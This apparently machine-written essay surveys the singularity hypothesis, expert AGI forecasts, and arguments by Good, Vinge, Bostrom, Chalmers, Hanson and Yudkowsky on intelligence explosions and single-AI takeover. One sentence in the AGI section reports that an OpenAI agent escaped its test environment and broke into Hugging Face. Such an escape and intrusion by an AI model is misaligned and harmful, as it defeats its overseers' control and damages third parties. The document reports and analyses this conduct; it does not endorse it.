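# The singularity hypothesis and the arrival of artificial general intelligence: how seriously experts take them

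## What the hypothesis says and what experts are asked about it

The singularity hypothesis is the claim that an intelligence explosion will follow once machines can improve their own design. In an intelligence explosion, artificial intelligence (AI) speeds up its own progress so sharply that years of advances arrive within months or less. The mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. The idea dates from the mid-twentieth century, and philosophers later restated it, including Nick Bostrom in 2008. It has since spread from speculative essays into surveys, economic models and company statements. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, said on a podcast that the singularity had already begun (TechCentral, 2026).

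### Good's argument and Vinge's word

The standard statement of the hypothesis comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than any person and could build a machine better than itself. That successor would be a better designer still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

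Much of Good's passage is true almost by definition, because a machine that outdoes people at everything intellectual also outdoes them at designing machines. But the explosion also depends on how much and how quickly each generation of machines improves on the one before, and the passage has no premise about either. Suppose the first redesign adds one unit of ability, the next adds half a unit, the next a quarter, and so on. Improvement never stops, yet the total gain never reaches two units. Much of the later dispute is about whether the gains from real AI research shrink in this way.

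Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, had earlier set a lower threshold, with the explosion beginning once a machine is "good enough" to design a better one. That requires skill at only one job, so an explosion could start before any machine matched people at every job. Good thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist within the twentieth century, but none did.

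The word "singularity" had a separate origin. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of technological progress approaching "some essential singularity", beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Von Neumann seems to have had ordinary progress in mind. The mathematician and science-fiction author Vernor Vinge tied the word to the creation of minds greater than human ones in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored.

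Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" experiments in their heads. Vinge argued by analogy that a mind able to run such experiments even faster would open a comparable gap between itself and us. He listed four ways such a mind could arise: superhuman computers, large networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological enhancement of the human brain. He also distinguished a human-like mind that is only much faster from one that is better in kind, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would produce any human insight.

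Vinge defines the singularity as the point at which our models of the future stop working. This goes further than Good's claim about the speed of progress, since very fast progress could still be fairly predictable. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. If it never came, he wrote, hardware improvement would level off because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips.

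### Timing, explosion and policy

People who argue about the singularity often treat three separate claims as one. The timing claim is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches skilled people across most or all cognitive work, will arrive by some date. The explosion claim is that very rapid self-improvement will follow. The policy claim is that governments should prepare for it.

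An engineer could consistently expect AGI by 2030 and reject the explosion claim if they thought that progress in AI depended mostly on long experiments on scarce chips. A million artificial researchers would have to wait for the same chips as the human ones. The engineer might still want governments to prepare for AGI, since machines that can do most office work would disrupt the labour market even without an explosion. Conversely, Good's forecast got the date wrong, but that leaves his 1965 argument for the explosion no weaker or stronger. Vinge accepted both the timing and the explosion but had little faith in prohibition. He argued that automation brings such a large competitive advantage that a law against it merely ensures that someone else develops it first.

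A good survey has separate questions about when AI will reach human level and whether an intelligence explosion will follow. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023. They asked when machines would reach human level. They also showed some participants the argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Those participants rated how likely the argument was to be "broadly correct". It covers technology in general, so a researcher who expected AI to improve explosively while medicine and energy lagged behind could reasonably rate it unlikely.

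### What counts as AGI

Forecasting AGI requires a more precise definition than the loose one above, and each study uses its own. Grace and colleagues defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as existing when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labour (FAOL) as existing when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. Both definitions concern feasibility, not adoption, and both exclude work such as jury service, where being human is itself the qualification. Superintelligence is a higher bar, defined as a general intelligence that vastly outperforms the best human minds in every significant cognitive domain.

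Even the abbreviation HLMI has more than one meaning. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom used it for machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is a far easier test. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at one point give this easier definition when reporting forecasts that Grace and colleagues collected using the harder one.

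By the end of 2026 AI systems could do research-level mathematics, write most of a software company's code and operate a computer by themselves, though their reliability was very uneven. OpenAI released one of the strongest, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, but 72.6% on a test of computer use and 57.9% on one of work in a command line. A more capable, unreleased OpenAI model produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, and Astra put the proof into a form that a computer can check and verified it. At Anthropic, another AI company, the Claude models had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May, according to TechCentral. In July an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment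 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI took days to identify the agent as its own. AI systems still lacked important abilities, and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, named continual learning, memory and consistency, as Tom's Guide reported in *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

In an interview with Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google treated generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. On this view, a system is general if the set of things one can ask of it is open-ended. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig held in 2023 that the language models of the day already met this standard, so he would have to count Astra as an AGI too.

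Astra does not meet the survey definition of HLMI. Grace and colleagues include physical tasks, such as installing the electrical wiring in a new house, and Astra is software that cannot do physical work. It is unclear whether Astra meets the standard in OpenAI's charter, which describes systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. OpenAI published no Astra result on GDPval, its test of professional work (EconoTimes, 2026).

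Measurements also depend on the set-up. ARC-AGI-3 places a system in unfamiliar game-like environments and leaves it to work out the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its reasoning from one request to the next. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, had warned that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

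Other definitions give a score instead of a yes-or-no answer. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, compares systems with a well-educated adult across ten domains of intelligence, drawn from the psychology of human intelligence testing. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory among the weakest areas. A system can do very well on examinations and still score poorly, because strength in one domain does not make up for the absence of ability in another.

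*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes a good case that much of this disagreement will persist as the field matures, though some might fade. It treats "general intelligence" as a contested concept in the philosopher W. B. Gallie's sense, meaning an internally complex term of praise that rival parties apply while knowing that others dispute it. Companies have adopted working definitions that suit their own plans. The AGI Society observed that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, gave neither a definition nor a test when they said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived or was arriving. The academics Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks also argued in *Nature* that current systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*),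 but people can still dispute which standards to use.

### How to read "50% by 2047"

Grace and colleagues published the best-known timeline (a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone) for HLMI, which puts the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 50%. Readers can easily mistake this for a claim that half of the experts expect HLMI by 2047, or that HLMI will arrive in that year.

Each participant supplied three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) through the three points, which gave the probability $F_i(t)$ that participant $i$ would assign to HLMI being feasible by year $t$. They then averaged the curves of all $n$ participants:

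$$\bar F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

This average reaches 50% in 2047. Two participants, one giving 90% by 2047 and the other 10%, would produce the same average, although neither thinks the odds are even. The average also reaches 10% in 2027, so the survey's participants collectively saw a real chance of HLMI within four years. The forecast assumes that science continues without major disruption. Because a gamma curve always climbs towards 100%, it cannot represent the view that HLMI will never come.

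The form of the question affects the answers a great deal. Half of the participants were given fixed years and asked for probabilities, and their combined answers put the 50% point 34 years away. The other half were given fixed probabilities and asked for years, and their 50% point was 17 years away. The published figure gives the two halves equal weight. FAOL sounds like nearly the same event as HLMI, but its date came out at 2116, almost 70 years later, and Grace and colleagues do not know why. That gap is a good reason to treat any single date from such a survey as uncertain.

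Forecasts also go out of date. The same participants put the solution of long-standing mathematical problems, such as a Millennium Prize problem, 27 years away. TechCentral reported that by August 2026 an internal version of Astra had produced ten results on problems open for at least a decade, all verified in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The Navier–Stokes proof followed in September. The participants' forecast was much too slow for problems of this kind, but it is much less clear how far that applies to house wiring, which they put 17 years away.

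### Who the experts are

Grace and colleagues contacted researchers who had published in six leading AI venues, and 15% took part. These researchers know the technology and have watched it develop, but they have no special training in forecasting and no particular knowledge of the economic and political forces that affect the pace of AI.

Researchers at the leading companies can see unreleased models and how much of their own work those models take over. This may be the most valuable evidence about the explosion claim, but outsiders see only what the companies disclose. The computer scientist Benjamin Rosman made this point to TechCentral, which added that Anthropic's 80% figure appeared in a post arguing for the company's preferred safety rules. Employees of these companies also have a financial and reputational stake in the answer.

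Economists usually forecast when AI will affect the economy rather than when a capability will first exist. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the first existence of a capability, its deployment in widely used products, and the onset of measurable effects on society. When American factories electrified, productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 can therefore both be right. Economists know a lot about such delays and about bottlenecks in production, but they rely on others for their assumptions about future machines.

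Philosophers can check whether the conclusion follows from the premises, as with the missing premise in Good's argument, and whether two people who say "AGI" mean the same thing. How fast returns to AI research diminish has to be measured, so their methods cannot settle it.

The last group consists of forecasters, including superforecasters, who have a proven record of accuracy in past tournaments. That record comes mostly from well-specified questions that resolve soon, and Sarma and colleagues doubt that the skill carries over to an unprecedented event. In one tournament, superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI after months of structured discussion. Forecasting platforms also need questions whose answers can eventually be checked, so they replace "AGI" with a narrower list of achievements. These are easier to reach, which probably makes the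 platforms' dates earlier than those in surveys.

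## Bostrom's 2008 statement of the hypothesis

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, stated the singularity hypothesis in *Superintelligence* (2009), a text of about a thousand words that shares its title with his 2014 book. He wrote it for Edge, a foundation that asks scientists, artists and other intellectuals one question a year and posts their answers online. The question for 2009 was "What will change everything?" Edge sent it out in December 2008 and received 151 answers, according to its *Everything Will Change* (2009). Edge (2009) posted a notice of the answers on 1 January, and the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) reprinted Bostrom's in full the next day, in *Bostrom, de Grey, Rushkoff answer Edge's Big Question for 2009*. So Bostrom almost certainly wrote the text in December 2008, and it came out around New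 Year's Day 2009.

Many of the more optimistic contributors echoed the idea of a singularity, and Bostrom was more reserved than some of them. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey, whose answer IEET printed beside Bostrom's, wrote that doubting the singularity had become almost heterodox in technologically sophisticated circles. De Grey expected self-improving AI and several other transformative technologies within a few decades, while Bostrom gave no date.

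### From brain power to superintelligence

Bostrom begins by arguing that people dominate the Earth because of their brains, and that every invention and theory has had to pass through a human mind. He concludes that human brain power is "arguably" the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. He does not defend this premise further, but much of his argument depends on it, because extra intelligence greatly speeds up progress only where a lack of intelligence is holding it back. If a drug trial takes five years because doctors must follow the patients for that long, a cleverer team may design a better trial but will still have to wait.

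Bostrom then points out that brain power is not fixed. About a quarter of the text concerns ways to increase it in people, including better schooling and infant nutrition, drugs that improve memory, genetic selection, spreadsheets, and institutions such as peer review that help groups think. His only practical recommendation is that people pursue all of these vigorously.

In the longer run, Bostrom expects machines to have large advantages over brains. The most obvious is speed, since an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one. A mind that ran a million times faster in every respect would do a year's thinking in about 32 seconds, although fast components do not guarantee a fast mind. Machines might also have better architectures and learning algorithms, which Bostrom considers harder to predict and possibly more important than speed. Software is also easy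 to copy, so a new copy of a machine intelligence could start with all the knowledge of its predecessors, whereas a child has to learn everything from the beginning. Bostrom concludes from these advantages only that people may one day be able to create superintelligence.

The possible routes range from techniques not based on biology, such as the hand-written rules of early AI, to whole brain emulation. In an emulation, researchers would slice and scan a real brain, build a three-dimensional map of its neurons and their connections, and simulate it on a powerful computer using models of how each component behaves. Bostrom thought that approaches inspired by the brain were more certain to succeed eventually, because researchers can copy, piece by piece, the one physical system already known to produce general intelligence. He added that some other approach, or a hybrid, might well succeed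 sooner. That was a sensible qualification, since the leading systems of 2026 are large neural networks only loosely based on the brain, and nobody has emulated a human brain.

Bostrom declined to forecast when human-level AI would arrive. He wrote that it "does not seem imminent" and that nobody was in a position to know whether it would take a couple of decades, many decades or centuries. He recommended giving some non-trivial credence to each. Probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5% for the three periods would fit this advice, and so would 10%, 40% and 50%. The advice is so broad that almost no arrival date could prove it wrong. A couple of decades from 2008 is about 2028, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said that human-level AI could arrive by then.

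### The explosion as one scenario

Bostrom was more confident about what would follow. He wrote that however long it took to reach human-level AI, the step from there to superintelligence was "likely to be much quicker". This is a claim about relative speed, so if human-level AI took forty years, a five-year step to superintelligence would satisfy it.

Bostrom then describes the intelligence explosion as "one type of scenario". A sufficiently advanced and easily modifiable machine intelligence, a "seed AI", designs a smarter version of itself, which uses its extra intelligence to improve itself again. Each cycle is faster than the one before, and radical superintelligence follows within weeks or hours. Bostrom calls this scenario "the singularity hypothesis" and doesn't give it a probability. In *The Future of Humanity*, an essay from the same period, he again writes that superintelligence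 is likely to follow swiftly once AI matches the human mind in general reasoning. There he attributes the step to further improvements in software and hardware and doesn't mention a seed AI.

I. J. Good's argument had no premise about how quickly each generation of machines improves on the last. Bostrom's scenario includes one, but it is too loose to yield "weeks, hours". Suppose the first cycle takes $T_0$ days and every later cycle takes a fixed fraction $q$ of the time of the one before it. All the cycles together then take

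$$T = T_0 + qT_0 + q^2T_0 + \dots = \frac{T_0}{1-q}$$

If the first cycle takes 30 days and each later cycle takes half as long as the one before, even an endless series is over in 60 days. If each cycle instead takes 99% as long as the last, the cycles still get faster, but the series lasts 3,000 days, or more than eight years. The size of the gains matters too. If each cycle in the 60-day series also adds half as much ability as the last, the total gain is less than twice that of the first cycle. Bostrom doesn't estimate how quickly the cycles shorten or how much ability each one adds.

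Bostrom also writes that the transition would be of pivotal significance whether it is "abrupt and singular, or more gradual and multi-polar". In a multi-polar transition, many systems would advance side by side, with none far ahead of the rest. A reader can therefore reject the idea of an intelligence explosion and still accept most of what Bostrom says about the importance of superintelligence. He thinks a superintelligence would be much better than people at inventing, planning and persuading, and could quickly develop technologies ranging from medical nanotechnology to weapons of all kinds.

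Bostrom leaves open whether the results would be good or bad. The potential benefits are clearly enormous, but the dangers include existential risk, which he defines in *The Future of Humanity* as the risk of a disaster that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Humanity's future might one day depend on whether the designers of a seed AI give it "human-friendly" goals. This gives governments a reason to take an interest, though Bostrom does not ask them to act.

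### The earlier paper and its critics

Bostrom had made a related case nearly a decade before in *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (2000), which he wrote in 1999 and which the journal *Futures* published in 2003 with commentaries by five critics. In his reply, *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, he restated the paper as three claims: people should assign a substantial probability to machines outsmarting humans within 50 years, this would have immense consequences, and the scenario therefore deserves serious attention. The original paper had made a weaker claim about probability. It concluded that there was no warrant for dismissing the possibility, which is compatible with giving it a 2% chance.

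The 50-year estimate relied heavily on hardware. Bostrom cited estimates that put the brain's processing power at between 100 million and 100 billion MIPS (millions of instructions per second), while the best supercomputer of the day managed about 10 million. IBM expected to have a machine with over 1 billion MIPS around 2005. The top of the range was 100 times higher, which is nearly seven doublings, so computers would reach it before 2019 if their power doubled every two years. Bostrom admitted that he could not analyse the software problem as rigorously. He mainly suggested working out how the brain learns and copying it, which would produce a system with a toddler's ability to learn and need for teaching.

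Bostrom also estimated that if computing speed kept doubling every two years, machines would think more than a hundred times faster than people within 14 years of reaching human level, since seven doublings multiply speed by 128. Better software could shorten this. He mentioned the possibility of a singularity, citing Vernor Vinge, but added that AI research might run into diminishing returns once the easy improvements were gone, and that there seemed to be "no clear way of predicting which way it will go". The 2008 text omits that caveat. It is vaguer than the paper about when human-level AI will arrive, but less guarded about an intelligence explosion.

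Ellen Jenkins, one of the critics, accepted that the scenario deserved attention but not that it was probable. Jenkins thought Bostrom had confused progress on modest AI projects with progress towards autonomous, hyper-intelligent machines, and was astonished that he considered cameras and robotic limbs an adequate substitute for human experience. Bostrom replied that his argument did not depend on what most AI researchers were working on. He also pointed out that people with severe sensory or motor impairments can develop normal cognitive abilities, so limited sensing and movement need not prevent intelligence.

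Steve Fuller accepted the probability but doubted the consequences. He argued that history depends on knowledge that a critical mass of reasonably well-off people can use, so superhuman computers would matter only if ordinary people could get them. Bostrom answered that copies would be cheap, and that even a handful of such machines could invent things that spread widely. Graham Molitor seemed to accept the paper's main claims. Rakesh Kapoor did not dispute them but considered the whole development undesirable, and asked whether AI would help to end hunger, war or climate change. Bostrom replied that this was a very high standard for a new technology, since even slight help with one of these problems could be hugely valuable, and that hardly any technology had a better chance than superintelligence of solving them all at once. He left open whether AI would raise or lower overall risk.

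Jerry Ravetz came closest to objecting to the idea of an intelligence explosion. He wrote that anyone familiar with the failures of large computer systems would soon give up fantasies of machines "just getting smarter and smarter". Bostrom took this to mean that software becomes so bulky and full of errors that the faults cancel the gains. He replied that the problem applied mainly to classical, rule-based AI, because brains work reliably even though their individual components are unreliable. This only partly answers Ravetz, because a brain's ability to tolerate the loss of some neurons does not show that humans or machines could easily design a better brain. Ravetz's complaint is similar to Bostrom's own caveat about diminishing returns, and the reply does not resolve either.

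### AI in *Global Catastrophic Risks*

Five months before the Edge text, Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a large collection of essays edited by Bostrom and the astrobiologist Milan Ćirković. It placed AI alongside asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war. According to Baum's (2009) review, the editors' introduction defines a global catastrophe as an event that causes at least roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. They argue that researchers should study such risks together, since only a comparison can show which are most pressing. The book groups AI with climate change and pandemics under unintended consequences, and puts nuclear war and nanotechnology under hostile acts. The editors concede that these categories overlap.

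Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence wrote the chapter on AI, *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008). He opened an early draft (Yudkowsky, 2006) by warning that the greatest danger of AI, by far, is that people decide too early that they understand it. As Baum summarises the chapter, AI is very difficult to assess but might eventually destroy humanity or, if it is "Friendly", protect humanity from all the other catastrophic risks. Bostrom's phrase "human-friendly" in the Edge text echoes this term. The possibility of protection complicates policy because a government that prevented superintelligence would lose a possible defence against every other danger in the book, whereas one that deflected an asteroid would give up nothing.

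The volume's main policy argument concerns catastrophic risks in general. The American judge Richard Posner used cost-benefit analysis to argue that society should try much harder to reduce them, even on very weak assumptions about the monetary value of human survival. The astronomer Martin Rees argued similarly in the foreword to *Global Catastrophic Risks* that people should multiply probability by consequences, as they do when they buy insurance. By this method, a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10 million deaths counts as much as 10,000 certain deaths.

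The method needs a probability, however, and Baum thought the likelihood of an AI catastrophe was very hard to estimate. He was still glad the editors had included AI, which he called an "exotic" risk without strong institutional research support. Rees gave AI three sentences, far fewer than climate change, and asked readers to keep their minds "open, or at least ajar" to ideas on the fringe of science fiction. Another reviewer described *Global Catastrophic Risks* as a whole as "risk assessment meets science fiction".

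### The text in the light of 2026

In the Edge text Bostrom assumed that machine intelligence would first reach a roughly human level and then pass it. Progress since then has been much less even. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, the Sydney professors Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter argue that human and machine intelligence do not lie on a single scale, since AI far exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do. OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem in the same month that its best released model failed more than a quarter of a test of computer use. This unevenness makes Bostrom's main prediction hard to check, because the step from human level to superintelligence may have no clear beginning. Its end is better defined, since a superintelligence must outperform people in every significant domain, which AI does not yet do.

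In July 2026 Bostrom told Business Insider that AI was showing the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but still lacked continual learning, as Shivam reported in *AI singularity explained*. He compared current systems to a brilliant and very well-educated recruit for whom every day is the first day at the job. This qualifies what he wrote in 2008 about copying, because each copy starts with an enormous education but what it learns at work does not automatically pass to the next one.

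Current systems also play a smaller part in their own development than a seed AI would. Der Spiegel (2026) reported that humans still decide which part of the code an AI system should improve, and that the systems are not yet good enough at evaluating their own results. According to the magazine, Anthropic's developers now leave most of their coding to AI but still have to check the results line by line. A seed AI would have to choose its own improvements and recognise which ones worked, or its self-improvement could stop after a single cycle.

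The intervals between new models have become shorter, as they do in Bostrom's scenario. Anthropic took 444 days to go from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, 186 days to release its next leading model and 73 to release the one after that, according to figures that Shivam took from Forbes. In 2026 the average was about 60 days. The interval thus fell by more than half twice, then by less than a fifth. Shorter intervals are weak evidence for an intelligence explosion, because companies choose when to release a model and what to call it, and models released closer together may improve less each time.

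In the same interview, Bostrom compared the singularity to falling into a black hole. A traveller crosses the event horizon, the boundary beyond which return is impossible, without noticing anything different. The comparison suits a gradual transition better than one that takes hours, which people would probably notice soon. Bostrom has also welcomed the gradual progress so far. He told the Swiss news site Watson that it is easier to take superintelligence seriously when AI improves from year to year, and that a sudden discovery would have left much less time to prepare. But steady progress up to human level could still be followed by a sudden jump, as in his 2008 scenario.

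Bostrom told Raskin in *Interview with Nick Bostrom* that researchers' current difficulties with alignment, the task of making AI systems act on human values, are "an unfortunate vindication". These difficulties support his 2008 concern about the goals people give to machines, but they are not evidence for a rapid intelligence explosion, since a system can have badly chosen goals whether or not it can improve itself.

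In 2026 Bostrom also tried to weigh the benefits against the danger, in a working paper called *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise certainly die, only later, as Exame's *'Todos morrem mesmo'* (2026) explains. He assumes that a superintelligence aligned with human interests could reduce everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which would raise average life expectancy to about 1,400 years. For a person with 40 years left to live, a gamble with probability $p$ of immediate human extinction then increases expected remaining life if

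$$(1-p)\times 1400 > 40$$

This holds for any $p$ below about 97%, the threshold that Exame reports. The result depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If success added only 40 years to the person's life, the threshold would fall to 50%. The calculation counts only people alive now. In a Wired interview quoted in Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk We Have to Take*, Bostrom acknowledged this restriction and described himself as a "fretful optimist". Much of the paper concerns when to launch superintelligence, and it does not recommend doing so at once.

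Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) presents the paper as a striking change from Bostrom's precautionary 2014 book, but the change looks smaller compared with his earlier writing. The Edge text gives equal weight to the enormous benefits and the existential risk. In his 2003 reply to Kapoor, Bostrom had already argued that even if AI increased overall risk, people would still have to weigh that against its potential benefits.

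## Philosophical arguments for and against an explosion

Neither Good nor Bostrom gave a firm reason to expect each generation of machines to improve greatly on the last. David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, tried to give one in *The Singularity* (2010). He set out the argument premise by premise, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

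### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
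4. So there will be AI++.

In Chalmers's argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so he could be right even if nothing ever happens as fast as Bostrom's "weeks, hours". Each step also holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a ban. Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, with people or machines deciding not to go on.

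Chalmers gives two reasons to expect human-level AI. The brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it much faster. Carl Shulman and Bostrom found a weakness in the argument from evolution. Evolution may have needed extraordinary luck to produce intelligence, and we would find that it had succeeded on our planet even if it failed on almost every other. In a 2012 reply to 26 commentaries, also called *The Singularity*, Chalmers accepted this as a real worry and relied mainly on emulation instead.

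The step from AI to AI+ requires what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children reliably creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because nobody knows how to improve the process to produce geniuses. Emulating a brain more faithfully doesn't produce a more intelligent one either. Machine learning does look extendible, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, so this step of the argument seems fairly secure.

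The explosion itself happens between AI+ and AI++. Let $I_0$ be the intelligence of the designers of the first AI+, and let $\delta$ be the ratio by which their creation surpasses them. If every system can build a successor that is better by at least the same ratio, then after $n$ generations

$$I_n \ge \delta^n I_0$$

If machines become 10% more intelligent with each generation, they reach 100 times their starting level after 49 generations. Sustaining such gains requires what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total gain levels off at about 21%. The result would be AI+, perhaps a very useful one, but not superintelligence. The thesis only has to hold for one kind of machine, and only for as many generations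 as it takes to reach superintelligence.

Chalmers offers little support for the proportionality thesis. He expects that a 10% gain in ability would lead to all sorts of breakthroughs, and he suggests that a relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. David Thorstad answers that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. The gap between Turing and an average person may not have been small, and plenty of more intelligent people may have lacked Turing's talent for design. It is also doubtful that Turing's machines could design anything. These replies are convincing, so the thesis remains an assumption.

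In 2012 Chalmers wrote that the prospects for a full singularity might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he called it a mild disappointment that none of the commentators had focused on it. The computer scientist Drew McDermott had objected that a series of ever smaller improvements reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that the argument defines each step as an improvement of at least $\delta$. That answers the formal objection but leaves open whether machines will be able to keep making improvements of that size.

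A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences proposed a parody of Good's argument. A superteacher surpasses everyone at teaching, including the teaching of teachers, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion" that nobody actually expects. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who teach 10% better, and that the capacity of the pupils' brains eventually limits what any teacher can do. AI differs from teaching because designers can increase a system's capacity as well as improve its training, but this doesn't establish that the gains will be proportionate.

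Others objected to the concept of intelligence. In a critical account of a Chalmers talk, published by IEET, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. Chalmers's paper does define them, but only by comparison with people and mice. It also gives a version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence. That version requires only an ability that helps a system create successors with more of the same ability, and a link between that ability and others people care about. Programming is an obvious candidate. Researchers can therefore test part of the dispute by measuring whether systems that become better programmers also become better scientists. The link could be weak, and an explosion in programming ability alone would be far less important than the one Good described.

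### One system or a whole economy

Chalmers's argument covers intelligent systems in general and does not settle whether one machine would get far ahead of the rest of the world. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this on a blog in late 2008, and Yudkowsky's institute later collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local" increase in capability, in which a single AI would go from unremarkable to far smarter than anything else within weeks or hours. Hanson expected many people and firms to improve many technologies, each borrowing from the others. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, published on Astral Codex Ten, summarizes Hanson's view with the example of gears making the steam engine possible and the steam engine making the railway possible.

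Hanson's best example was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help their makers build better tools. In 1968, after years of work on this plan, Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, decades before most people used them. Hanson argued that if a small group with a head start could ever improve itself into dominance, this team should have. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, and its tools had not made it radically productive even at improving tools. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

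He later made the same point about cities. New York's land was worth trillions of dollars because of how the city was organised, yet nobody fears that someone will discover a deep theory of cities, use it to build a perfect city and take over the world. Cities work because many details are right, and Hanson thought the same was true of minds.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools left their users' brains unchanged, but an AI that invented a better way to store memories could install it in itself and use the improved memory to look for the next improvement. His best example was human evolution. Human brains are only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our body size, yet people can do things no chimpanzee can. Natural selection produced these brains by blind trial and error, and Yudkowsky saw no sign of diminishing returns up to the human level. This is good evidence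 that large gains in ability need not require proportionally larger brains, but weaker evidence about what lies beyond the human level. Yudkowsky himself wrote that the jump from chimpanzees to humans only "lightly" suggested a threshold. Humans also took over the world as a species that shares knowledge, which fits Hanson's view.

Yudkowsky argued that self-improvement should either fizzle out or explode. He compared it to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron releases slightly fewer than one new neutron on average and grows if it releases slightly more. Earlier self-improving programs had fizzled out. An optimising compiler, for example, which rewrites code to run faster, can speed itself up once but then gains nothing more. Yudkowsky thought steady growth very unlikely because it would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate.

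A simple equation shows why this is too quick. Suppose ability $I$ grows at a rate that depends on its current level:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = cI^{a}$$

If $a$ is greater than 1, ability becomes infinite in a finite time. If $a$ equals 1, growth is exponential. For every value between 0 and 1, ability keeps growing, but by a smaller percentage each year. At $a = \tfrac{1}{2}$, it eventually grows roughly with the square of time. Many outcomes therefore lie between fizzling out and exploding, and we need evidence to determine the value of $a$. Yudkowsky had a more complicated chain of feedback loops in mind and doubted that equations like this could describe a self-improving AI, but without them his either-or conclusion has no mathematical guarantee. Richard Ngo made a related criticism in a later exchange with Yudkowsky, *3rd discussion*. He argued that Yudkowsky relied on one very powerful abstraction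 and neglected how messy such abstractions become in the real world.

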